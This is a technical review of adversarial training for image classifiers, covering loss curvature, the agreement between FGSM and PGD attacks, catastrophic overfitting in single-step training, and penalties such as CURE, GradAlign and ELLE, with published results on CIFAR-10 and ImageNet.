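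The penalty uses only the FGSM direction because averaging over random directions would require many more gradients, and the gradient tends to point in directions of high curvature. Training started from networks that had already been trained normally, and it lasted 20 epochs. The distance h rose from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stayed fixed.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with PGD-20 at 8/255 as the attack. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues (2017).

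| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

On SVHN, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-10 at 12/255 from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

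The gains don't seem to come from misleading gradients. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from loss values alone, left accuracy at 44.5%. These tests predate AutoAttack, a stronger attack that might have found more errors.

CURE's eigenvalues were close to those of the adversarially fine-tuned network. During training, the estimated sum of squared eigenvalues fell along with the penalty, even though the penalty covers only one direction per image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature drives the gain in robustness and is "not a mere by-product" of adversarial training. CURE was still 4 to 7 points less robust on CIFAR-10, which they suggest may be due to higher-order effects or poorly tuned settings.

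### Curvature along the FGSM direction

*Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, by Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, applies a similar measure to networks trained on FGSM. It compares the gradients at the two ends of the full FGSM step:

$$R = \lVert \nabla_x J(x + \epsilon s) - \nabla_x J(x) \rVert_2, \qquad s = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x)).$$

While a ResNet-18 was training on FGSM perturbations of CIFAR-10, R surged and accuracy under PGD dropped at the same time. The finished network classified 90.8% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.1% under PGD-20. When the same architecture trained on PGD perturbations, R stayed small, and the finished network's accuracy was 50.6% under FGSM and 44.4% under PGD-20.

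Huang and colleagues then trained a network on FGSM perturbations, adding R to the loss as a penalty. The network reached 51.0% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD-20, slightly better than PGD training. Fifty epochs took 106 minutes instead of 214.

They repeated the comparison on six architectures. The table gives each network's average R and the gap, in percentage points, between its accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under PGD-20.

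| Architecture | R, PGD training | Gap, PGD training | R, FGSM with penalty | Gap, FGSM with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.487 | 6.2 | 0.324 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.442 | 4.2 | 0.309 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.565 | 6.4 | 0.338 | 4.9 |
| WideResNet-22, width 1 | 0.282 | 2.4 | 0.245 | 3.0 |
| WideResNet-22, width 5 | 0.502 | 5.7 | 0.262 | 3.3 |
| WideResNet-22, width 10 | 0.504 | 5.8 | 0.319 | 3.8 |

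Across the twelve networks, the correlation between R and the gap is 0.83, so networks whose gradients change less tend to show closer agreement. However, the gap was slightly wider for ResNet-34 and the narrowest WideResNet, even though the penalty lowered R.

Huang and colleagues argue that curvature makes FGSM and PGD perturbations point in different directions. They illustrate this with a diagram but do not measure the angle between the perturbations. R also includes stretching and depends on the gradient's overall size, so halving the length of every gradient without changing its direction would halve R but leave the attacks as far apart as before.

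### Curvature in the activation function

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, March 2026) varied curvature by changing the network's activation function. It used three families of smooth functions, each with a parameter α that sets how sharply the function bends. One was softplus. Another was Swish, t/(1 + e^{−αt}), whose second derivative peaks at α/2. The second derivative of the third peaks at α.

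For the main experiment, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for every whole-number α from 1 to 50 in each family, then tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. Below 15, the curves for the three families nearly coincided when plotted against this maximum. The best value was in the same range in tests with a WideResNet, two other training methods and CIFAR-100.

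| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mish | 0.36 | 48.75 |
| Swish, α = 1 | 0.5 | 48.08 |
| GELU | 0.80 | 51.69 |
| ELU | 1.0 | 43.11 |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 54.57 |
| Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 54.79 |
| ReLU | Infinite | 51.37 |

The two Swish rows give the cleanest comparison, since only α differs, and the sharper version is 6.7 points better. But the maximum second derivative cannot be the only factor, because ELU has a higher maximum than GELU and scores 8.6 points lower, while ReLU, with an infinite maximum, almost matches GELU. Each combination of settings had only one training run, so small differences may be chance.

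Yu and colleagues suggest that activations with very low curvature make the network too close to linear to learn well, while those with very high curvature make the loss sharp as a function of the weights. They derived how the activation's second derivative affects the weight Hessian for a squared loss, then measured the Hessian's diagonal on networks trained without adversarial examples. The diagonal was smallest in magnitude when the activation's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. They did not measure the loss's curvature with respect to the input or compare FGSM with PGD, so their results don't show how activations affect agreement between the two attacks.

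An earlier study, *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), found that activations with low curvature largely prevented robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on test images declines as adversarial training continues. The two findings are compatible, because a low-curvature activation can both reduce overfitting and lower the best accuracy the network reaches.

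### From weights to inputs

A loss that is flat in the weights isn't generally flat in the inputs. Yao and colleagues use the loss (θx − y)² as an example, with one weight θ and one input x. Its second derivative is 2x² with respect to the weight and 2θ² with respect to the input, so either can be large while the other is small. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, makes the same distinction and measures smoothness by how successive input derivatives grow, though only on a toy problem and MNIST.

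Training with a larger learning rate tends to favour flatter regions of weight space. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) prove that this flatness carries over to a smaller leading eigenvalue of the input Hessian if training is close to convergence, the loss is twice differentiable, and a certain ratio of layer activations to weights and input sensitivities doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

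Their experiments measured how sharply the gradient turns, rather than total curvature, by finding a small perturbation of each image that changed the gradient's direction as much as possible while changing the outputs little. The score is the distance between the two gradients, each scaled to unit length, minus a penalty for any change in the outputs. On a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average score was 0.61 after ordinary training, 0.21 after adversarial training and 0.10 after training with a large learning rate. Without the output penalty, these scores would correspond to angles of about 36°, 12° and 6°. Scores varied widely between images. For a vision transformer, they were much closer together across the three training methods, at 0.11, 0.08 and 0.07.

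These results suggest that adversarial training reduces turning as well as total curvature, at least on the ResNet. They also show that a large learning rate can reduce turning without adversarial examples. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not report accuracy under FGSM or PGD, so it is unclear whether the network trained with a large learning rate was also robust.

### How far the evidence is causal

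The update rules imply that changes in the gradient's direction affect whether the two attacks agree, because an l-infinity PGD run started from the clean image leaves the line FGSM steps along only when a gradient entry changes sign.

The link between curvature and robustness is harder to establish, because curvature measured on the loss partly reflects the network's confidence, which can change without affecting robustness. For example, halving all the logits of a two-class network changes none of its decisions, so every image stays exactly as far from an error. But halving them makes the leading eigenvalue 37 times as large for an image whose logits originally differed by 10, and cuts it by 70% for an image whose logits differed by 1.

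In 2018, Yao and colleagues found a case where curvature and robustness moved in opposite directions. They trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with different batch sizes, the number of images used for each weight update. The table compares two of these networks on test images, using FGSM with a budget of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale.

| Batch size | Leading input eigenvalue | Gradient length | Accuracy under FGSM (%) |
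|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 234.5 | 23.55 | 43.30 |
| 512 | 100.0 | 10.42 | 25.08 |

The network trained with the larger batch had less than half the curvature and gradient length, but it made more errors. Yao and colleagues suggest that its decision boundaries may be less stable. FGSM is a weak test for ordinary networks, but Yao and colleagues report that a ten-step version gave the same results in these experiments.

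CURE and the penalty on R provide stronger evidence than correlations because they change curvature deliberately and robustness improves. But both penalties fall when the gradient changes less in direction, when it changes less in length, or when all gradients become shorter, and neither study separates these effects. Any of them could improve robustness. In the theorem above, for example, a shorter gradient also increases the distance to an error. A penalty on the cosine between gradients would not constrain their length, so comparing it with a penalty on length alone, at equal clean accuracy, would help separate the causes.

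## Why does training on single-step perturbations destroy the agreement?

FGSM and PGD usually agree well early in FGSM training, but if the training fails they hardly agree at all. FGSM takes its direction from the network's gradient, so each weight update changes both the network's outputs and the perturbations it will train on next. The training loss can therefore fall because the network becomes robust, or because the loss surface around each image curves so that the single step misses the harmful perturbations.

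### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, stated this choice formally. FGSM training minimises the loss at the FGSM image, x_F, instead of the highest loss in the box. For a flexible enough network, they argue, this objective has at least two very different global minima. At the robust one,

$$J(x_F) \approx \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x + \delta) \approx 0.$$

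At the other, which they call degenerate, the FGSM loss is just as low but the true maximum is not:

$$J(x_F) \ll \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(x + \delta).$$

A one-dimensional example shows how the degenerate minimum works. Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step taken, and suppose the loss exceeds its clean value by 4ht(1 − t), with h > 0. The slope at the clean image is 4h, so FGSM takes the full step to t = 1. The loss is back at its clean value there, but it is higher by h at the halfway point. PGD with small steps climbs to the halfway point and stays near it. FGSM training computes the loss only at t = 1, so its objective does not penalize a larger h.

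The loss at the end of an FGSM step can even drop below its value on the clean image. The loss always increases at the start of the step, so in that case it must rise and then fall. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the images produced by such steps abnormal adversarial examples, and reports that a few of them appear before a network's robustness collapses.

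### Label leaking

An early sign of the problem appeared in 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on FGSM perturbations and it became much more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. They concluded that the network had learned to recognise the label from the perturbation, because FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. They called this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network classifies the image correctly after a perturbation computed from the true label, but wrongly after one computed without it.

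The effect disappeared when the attack took many steps or did not use the true label. It also occurred on MNIST, where Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network leaked at most 79 of 10,000 test labels, too few for anyone to have noticed.

To avoid label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues trained their final network, an Inception v3 image classifier, on adversarial images made with a single step towards the class it considered least likely. The table shows its accuracy in per cent. Both attacks have a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale.

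| Training | Clean | Single step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.4 | 29.5 | 0.7 |
| Single-step adversarial | 77.6 | 73.9 | 1.5 |

The attack no longer used the true label, but the network still had almost no robustness to the iterative version. Label leaking therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

### Gradient masking and the random step

A year later, Tramèr and colleagues examined the same adversarially trained Inception v3 and attributed its apparent robustness to gradient masking, in which the gradient is a poor guide to harmful perturbations that still exist. The single step reached on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss on a standard Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become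 flat.

If the misleading curvature lies close to the clean image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built the R+FGSM attack on this idea. It takes a random step of size α and spends the rest of the budget on one gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x', y)).$$

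The table gives error rates in per cent on ImageNet, with α = ε/2 and the least-likely-class version of each attack.

| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | After single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |

On the standard network, two gradient steps were the strongest attack. On the adversarially trained network, replacing the first gradient step with a random one caused more errors, so the gradient at the clean image gave a worse first step than a random direction.

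Transferring perturbations between networks gave further evidence of masking. Perturbations from a standard Inception v4 caused an error rate of 36.3% on the adversarially trained network, compared with 26.6% for perturbations from the network's own gradient. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network also fooled Inception v4 less often than those from the standard Inception v3 (31.1% versus 39.2%). Training had made the attack produce weaker perturbations as well as making the network more resistant to them.

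Adding a random step to the attack did not solve the training problem. An MNIST network trained on R+FGSM reached over 90% accuracy under that attack but 18% under PGD-20.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020, *Fast is better than free* reported that accuracy under PGD can drop to zero within an epoch, even on the training images, and named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The table shows how the outcome depended on FGSM's starting point and step size in training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

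| Start of the step | Step size | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy does not show which two networks failed. The paper suggested that random starts help because they make the perturbations more varied, whereas plain FGSM produces only perturbations at the corners of the box.

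*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tested this idea by training on PGD-10 perturbations after moving each one to a corner. The resulting network scored 50.64% under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so perturbations from inside the box were unnecessary. Randomness wasn't essential either. With early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% from a random start. The paper concludes that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps the straight-line approximation more accurate. At a budget of 10/255, however, training with random starts also collapsed to 0%.

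The same paper tracked a ResNet-18 through FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Until the collapse, around epoch 23, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Then several measures changed within one epoch.

| Measure on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD (%) | 40.1 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy under FGSM (%) | 43.5 | 86.7 |
| Cosine between gradients at the clean image and a random point in the box | 0.95 | 0.05 |

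The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time, so all three kinds of agreement failed together.

Qin and colleagues' 2019 measurements of the linearity error γ fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, γ was on the order of 10 after adversarial training with one or two steps, and on the order of 0.1 after four or more. The earlier 2γ bound therefore gave a useful guarantee for the single step only on networks trained with four or more steps. However, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that two-step training (PGD-2) produced a robust network at a perturbation budget of 8/255, although it collapsed at larger budgets.

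### How one filter can bend the loss

Catastrophic overfitting does not require a deep network. In the same paper, a network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed between epochs 5 and 6 of training on FGSM perturbations of CIFAR-10 at 10/255. The network is small enough that we can see how the collapse happened.

Consider the contribution of a single filter w. It computes w·z + b for each patch z of the image, applies a ReLU and multiplies the result by an output weight u:

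$$f(x) = \sum_j u_j \max(w \cdot z_j + b,\, 0) + c.$$

A patch adds uⱼw to the input gradient if its ReLU is active and nothing if it is not. Let A be the set of active patches on the clean image, and A′ the set after adding noise. The cosine between the two gradients is then

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_{j \in A \cap A'} u_j^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{j \in A} u_j^2 \;\sum_{j \in A'} u_j^2}}.$$

The cosine is close to 1 if the noise leaves nearly the same patches active, and close to 0 if it activates many new ones.

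After the collapse, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector. A simple version multiplies the central pixel by 4 and subtracts its four neighbours. On an evenly lit patch the result is zero at any brightness, so even slight noise can dominate it. Uniform noise of up to 10/255 (0.039) per pixel gives the result a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the bias is −0.02, the ReLU is inactive on the clean patch, but noise activates it about 44% of the time.

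Suppose an image has 100 patches with equal output weights. If two are active on the clean image, 50 are active after noise and one is active in both cases, the cosine between the two gradients is 1/√(2 × 50), or 0.1. Similarly, in the trained network, the Laplace filter's outputs were mostly negative on the clean image, and random noise made nearly half of them positive. FGSM computes its gradient while most of these units are inactive, so the gradient contains little information about the filter that can dominate the output after the step.

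The filter and its output weights also grew much larger than the others as training continued. Setting this one filter to zero raised the gradient cosine from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

The paper also proves that, at the start of FGSM training, a randomly initialised single-layer network with enough filters and patches has a gradient cosine of at least 0.5. The cosine is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the image. ResNet-18 started at 0.85. In deep networks, however, the paper found no particular filter responsible for the collapse.

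### Distorted boundaries and epsilon overfitting

Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, looked at images along the FGSM step as well as at its end. They found that a collapsed network may classify an image correctly after the full step but misclassify it after a smaller step in the same direction, which they call decision boundary distortion. We would expect this from the earlier example, where the loss peaks between the clean image and the point that the network trains on.

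Teymourian and colleagues measured FGSM accuracy over a range of step sizes and found that it can rise and fall as the step grows. For a collapsed network trained at 8/255, accuracy was low after a step of 2/255 but high after one of 6/255. They also stepped in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss at first. In that direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 but low at 6/255, so a step that initially lowered the loss could still end in an error. They called this pattern epsilon overfitting because the network does well only at certain perturbation sizes.

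Their explanation is that a fixed, fairly large step with little variety in size or direction reaches only a few narrow regions, so the network lowers its loss there instead of across the whole box. Kurakin and colleagues had similarly reported in 2016 that networks trained at one budget became robust only at that budget. They therefore chose a random budget between 0 and 16 for each image, but their network still failed against iterative attacks.

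Training on PGD-10 perturbations moved to the corners of the box produced a robust network, so a fixed perturbation size alone does not cause the collapse. Varying the step may help FGSM training, but how well each perturbation approximates the worst case also matters.

### A collapse within 100 batches

Most studies evaluate a network only once per epoch, too rarely to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The table compares the last healthy checkpoint from one of these runs with the first collapsed one, saved 100 batches later.

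| Measure | Last healthy checkpoint | First collapsed checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the training-attack and PGD-10 directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 (%) | 44 | 11 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 73 | 80 |

Clean accuracy rose because the training attack had almost stopped doing harm, so the network was in effect training on clean images.

Using checkpoints every 50 batches, Pan found that direction agreement, measured by cosine, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches, and accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed only afterward. Teymourian and colleagues use a gradient cosine called PertAlign as a warning. In their run, it began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

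Images lose robustness at different times during the collapse. About 16% of the previously robust images lost it at least 100 batches before the median image did. Images with the smallest gap between the true class's score and the next highest score tended to fail first. In a second, independently trained network, images lost robustness in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48).

After the collapse, a weak iterative attack can be as misleading as FGSM. The network had 86% robust accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255, but PGD-10 fooled it on most images. Pan attributes this difference to gradient masking. PGD-3 may also have been weaker because its three steps can move a pixel by only 6/255, less than the budget of 8/255.

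### The path from averaged to collapsed weights

Pan also saved a running average of the weights at each checkpoint. After every update, the new average is 99.95% of the old average plus 0.05% of the current weights. Throughout the collapse, the network with averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD-10 and a cosine of 0.75–0.83. (Pan recalculated the batch-normalisation statistics before each of these tests, and the effect disappears without that step.)

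To see what separates the robust weights from the collapsed ones, Pan moved along the straight line between the average θ̄ and the current weights θ:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \bar\theta + \lambda(\theta - \bar\theta), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The experiment used 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack at every point on the line between the two checkpoints in each pair. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level on every path and was no lower at the collapsed end. On the six paths from after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD-10, with most of the drop beyond λ = 0.6–0.8.

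Pan concludes that the training loss barely changes along this direction in weight space. If so, the average update along it is close to zero, and training neither pushes the weights towards collapse nor pulls them back. Random variation between batches can then carry them into collapse.

The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than it may seem to, because it starts from the average rather than from the weights just before the collapse. Averaging often lowers the loss by itself, which could hide a further reduction caused by collapsing.

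Label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the true class to the others, may also make the loss look flatter. Pan's training protocol moves 40%. If it spreads this evenly over all ten classes, the smoothed loss cannot fall below 1.44, and a uniform guess gives a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change at a loss of 1.9 is not negligible, because it is 0.14, or about a sixth of the range from 1.44 to 2.30.

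Delay also partly explains why the averaged network stayed robust during the collapse. After 100 updates, the weights from those updates make up only 5% of the average, so it could hardly have changed much. But delay does not explain everything, because in seven of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an earlier benchmark, the averaged network did not collapse during the 100 epochs of training.

Pan suggests that random drift largely cancels in the average. This is true if the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, but not if they follow a random walk, because the running average of a random walk still has about a third of the walk's variance.

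### Resetting the weights to their average

If the averaged weights remain robust, training can return to them. Pan's remedy is to measure accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average. It does this at most five times, with at least three epochs between resets. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every observed collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points.

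The timing of the reset matters a great deal. One run that reset at the 8-point threshold ended with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a 10-point threshold, the same run reset one epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and ended with 7.94%. A reset at a fixed epoch, without any test for collapse, gave 49.99%, which supports the idea that returning to the average rescues the network.

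Pan combined the resets with a single-step training method that also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and perturbed images. The table gives average accuracy (%) under AutoAttack at 8/255. The training programs keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so plain FGSM training does not score zero.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
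| PGD | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 |
| Best earlier fast method | 50.10 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| Penalised single-step training with resets | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 |

A run of the new method took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training. The resets contributed little to these averages. None occurred on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, and only one of four CIFAR-10 runs had any. Without the reset rule, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

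Resetting the weights did not fix plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34%. When resets were unlimited, the program made 68 in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually shifts the average too. That makes random wandering a poor explanation for plain FGSM, the method used in the detailed study of the collapse. A persistent bias is closer to Tramèr and colleagues' account, because it means something in the training keeps pushing the weights the same way.

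In one of the collapsed runs without resets, the attack directions unusually still agreed even though robustness failed. The cosine between them stayed at about 0.85, and accuracy on the held-out images was 59% under PGD-10, but accuracy on test images was 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack.

### Choosing between the explanations

Boundary distortion describes the shape of the loss after a collapse, but doesn't identify which features of the perturbation the network uses. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network later assigns a chosen class to any image containing the trigger. Zhao and colleagues suggest that FGSM perturbations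 contain a weak trigger for each class and that the network processes the trigger through a separate pathway.

To test this, they added a penalty on the part of the perturbation that images of the same class share. With this penalty, a ResNet-18 trained with random-start FGSM at 16/255 finished with 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10 instead of 0%. This fits the trigger explanation, but the penalty could have prevented the collapse in some other way. They also found that collapsed networks have some weights far from their layer's average. One epoch of training on clean images could undo the collapse, but it tended to return when FGSM training resumed.

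Zhao and colleagues also found that, within a class, perturbations from FGSM training resembled one another less than those from PGD training. This is harder to reconcile with a shared trigger. They suggest that PGD may find more meaningful directions, which would make its perturbations more alike.

A related explanation is label leaking, a shortcut in which the network classifies the perturbation instead of the object in the picture. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely stopped using cross-class features, which help to recognise more than one class, as wheels do for cars and trucks. This loss could result from relying on a shortcut, so it does not by itself identify the cause of the collapse.

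These explanations are largely compatible. Random drift or a systematic push could change the weights so that the network responds to a class signal in the perturbation, and that response could produce the distorted boundary. They conflict on narrower points, which experiments could settle.

We can test whether the perturbation carries a class signal by moving it between images. Suppose we compute an FGSM perturbation for an image of a cat and add it to an image of a ship. If the perturbation carries a class signal, a collapsed network should become more likely to classify the ship as a cat. If the loss has only become curved around individual training images, there should be no consistent shift towards that class. Averaging the perturbations of many cat images before adding them would test for a trigger that the whole class shares.

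The explanations also differ on how much of the network is involved. In the single-layer network, removing one filter restored most of the gradient alignment. In a deep network, Pan took the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most and reset them to their values before the collapse. This raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. The damage was therefore spread widely, which counts against the idea that a small, isolated pathway causes the collapse. Restoring only the outlying weights that Zhao and colleagues found would test their explanation more directly.

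The sharpest disagreement is over whether the collapse lowers the training loss. The doubling of FGSM accuracy in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* suggests that it does, while Pan's nearly flat path suggests that it does not. A cleaner experiment would measure the unsmoothed training loss between the weights just before and just after a collapse, then restart training many times from the earlier checkpoint with the batches in a different order each time. If training systematically pushes the weights toward collapse, most restarts should fail at about the same time and with similar weight changes, whereas random drift should make the timing and the changes vary widely.

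## Can training keep the loss straight enough for one step?

FGSM training collapses when the loss at the end of the full step is low but the loss elsewhere in the box is high. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by adding a penalty that keeps the loss close to a straight line, so that one step stays a good attack. Others have changed the perturbation, by adding more noise or by shortening the step when the loss curves.

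### Penalising the linearity error

In 2019, Qin and colleagues put γ, the largest gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation, into the training objective:

$$J(x) + \lambda\gamma + \mu\,|\delta_\gamma \cdot g|.$$

Here δ_γ is the perturbation at which the gap is largest, g is the input gradient at the clean image, and λ and μ weight the two penalties. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, so training never directly minimizes the loss at an adversarial image.

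A low clean loss and a low γ are enough for robustness, because cross-entropy cannot fall below zero. For any permitted δ, the straight-line approximation in the opposite direction gives

$$0 \le J(x - \delta) \le J(x) - \delta \cdot g + \gamma,$$

so δ·g is at most J(x) + γ. The loss at x + δ is at most J(x) + δ·g + γ, and therefore

$$J(x + \delta) \le 2\,(J(x) + \gamma).$$

If the clean loss is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss above 0.6. The true class keeps a probability of at least about 55%, so the answer stays correct. Qin and colleagues derive a related bound from a quadratic approximation and conclude that penalizing γ alone is enough. They kept the third term because it helped in practice, especially on ImageNet.

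Training still has to search for δ_γ with gradient steps, but it needs fewer than PGD training does. On ImageNet at 4/255, it used two steps instead of 30 and took 7 hours instead of 36 on 128 Google TPU cores. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting ResNet-152 networks on the first 1,000 test images.

| Budget | Training | Search steps | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
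| 4/255 | PGD | 30 | 69.2 | 39.7 |
| 4/255 | γ penalty | 2 | 72.7 | 47.0 |
| 16/255 | PGD | 30 | 64.1 | 6.3 |
| 16/255 | γ penalty | 10 | 51.2 | 6.1 |

A comparison on CIFAR-10 helps explain why so few steps are enough. With two search steps, adversarial training reached 0% accuracy under Qin and colleagues' strongest attack, while training with the γ penalty and μ = 0 reached 44.5%. In adversarial training, curvature that keeps a short search from finding the maximum lowers the training loss, but the penalty makes that curvature raise the loss if the search finds it.

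### Penalising misaligned gradients

GradAlign, which *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* introduced in 2020, doesn't need a search. As a penalty, it is one minus the gradient cosine described earlier, with x + η a random point in the box:

$$\Omega = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x J(x),\; \nabla_x J(x + \eta)\big).$$

GradAlign adds a multiple of Ω to the training loss on the single-step perturbation. Shortening the gradients can lower CURE's curvature penalty, but it does not by itself lower Ω, because the cosine ignores gradient length. On a two-class linear classifier, where FGSM is optimal even though the logistic loss curves, Ω is zero but γ is not. Compared with the γ penalty, GradAlign therefore more closely targets the changes in gradient direction that make FGSM and PGD differ.

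On CIFAR-10, FGSM training with random starts had failed at 10/255, but with GradAlign it stayed stable at every budget up to 16/255, and also at 24/255 and 32/255. It also stayed stable for 200 epochs and matched the clean accuracy of PGD-10 training. Below about 6/255, every method performed almost equally well, so the penalty made little difference.

Teymourian and colleagues count three forward and two backward passes per update, compared with two of each for FGSM. The extra computation is larger than this count suggests, because Ω is made of gradients and the weight update has to differentiate through them (double backpropagation). *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that this makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training.

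### Penalising the gap between a mixture and its ends

ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement), which Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids double backpropagation by using only loss values. The training program draws two random points in the box, x_a and x_b, and a random mixing weight t between 0 and 1. It then compares the loss at the mixed point with the mixture of the two losses:

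$$x_c = (1-t)\,x_a + t\,x_b, \qquad E = \big(J(x_c) - (1-t)J(x_a) - tJ(x_b)\big)^2.$$

If the loss is a straight line between the two points, E is zero.

Take the earlier example, L = 3a + 1.2b − 2ab with ε = 1, and mix two points equally.

| Point | (a, b) | L |
|---|---|---|
| x_a | (0.8, −0.4) | 2.56 |
| x_b | (−0.2, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| x_c | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.96 |

The average of the two end losses is 1.46, so the gap is −0.5 and the penalty E is 0.25. For comparison, γ is 2 on this function, and Ω is 0.12 if GradAlign's random point is x_a.

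For a quadratic loss, with d = x_b − x_a, the gap equals

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,t(1-t)\, d^{\top} H d.$$

ELLE therefore measures the second derivative along a random line through the box. A single draw can miss the curvature. If the two points in the example differ only in a, the penalty is zero, because L is straight in that direction. Like γ but unlike Ω, ELLE also penalises curvature that changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

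Computing E takes three forward passes, which can run as one larger batch. Teymourian and colleagues found that ELLE used about three times as much memory as their own single-step method and took twice as long.

### What strong penalties cost

Keeping the loss straight limits what the network can learn. By the inequality above, ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries cannot exceed J(x) + γ. If the clean loss and γ are both small, the network's output can change only slowly throughout the box. A larger budget makes this limit harder to meet when images of different classes are similar. Either the loss must then curve or the clean loss must be higher.

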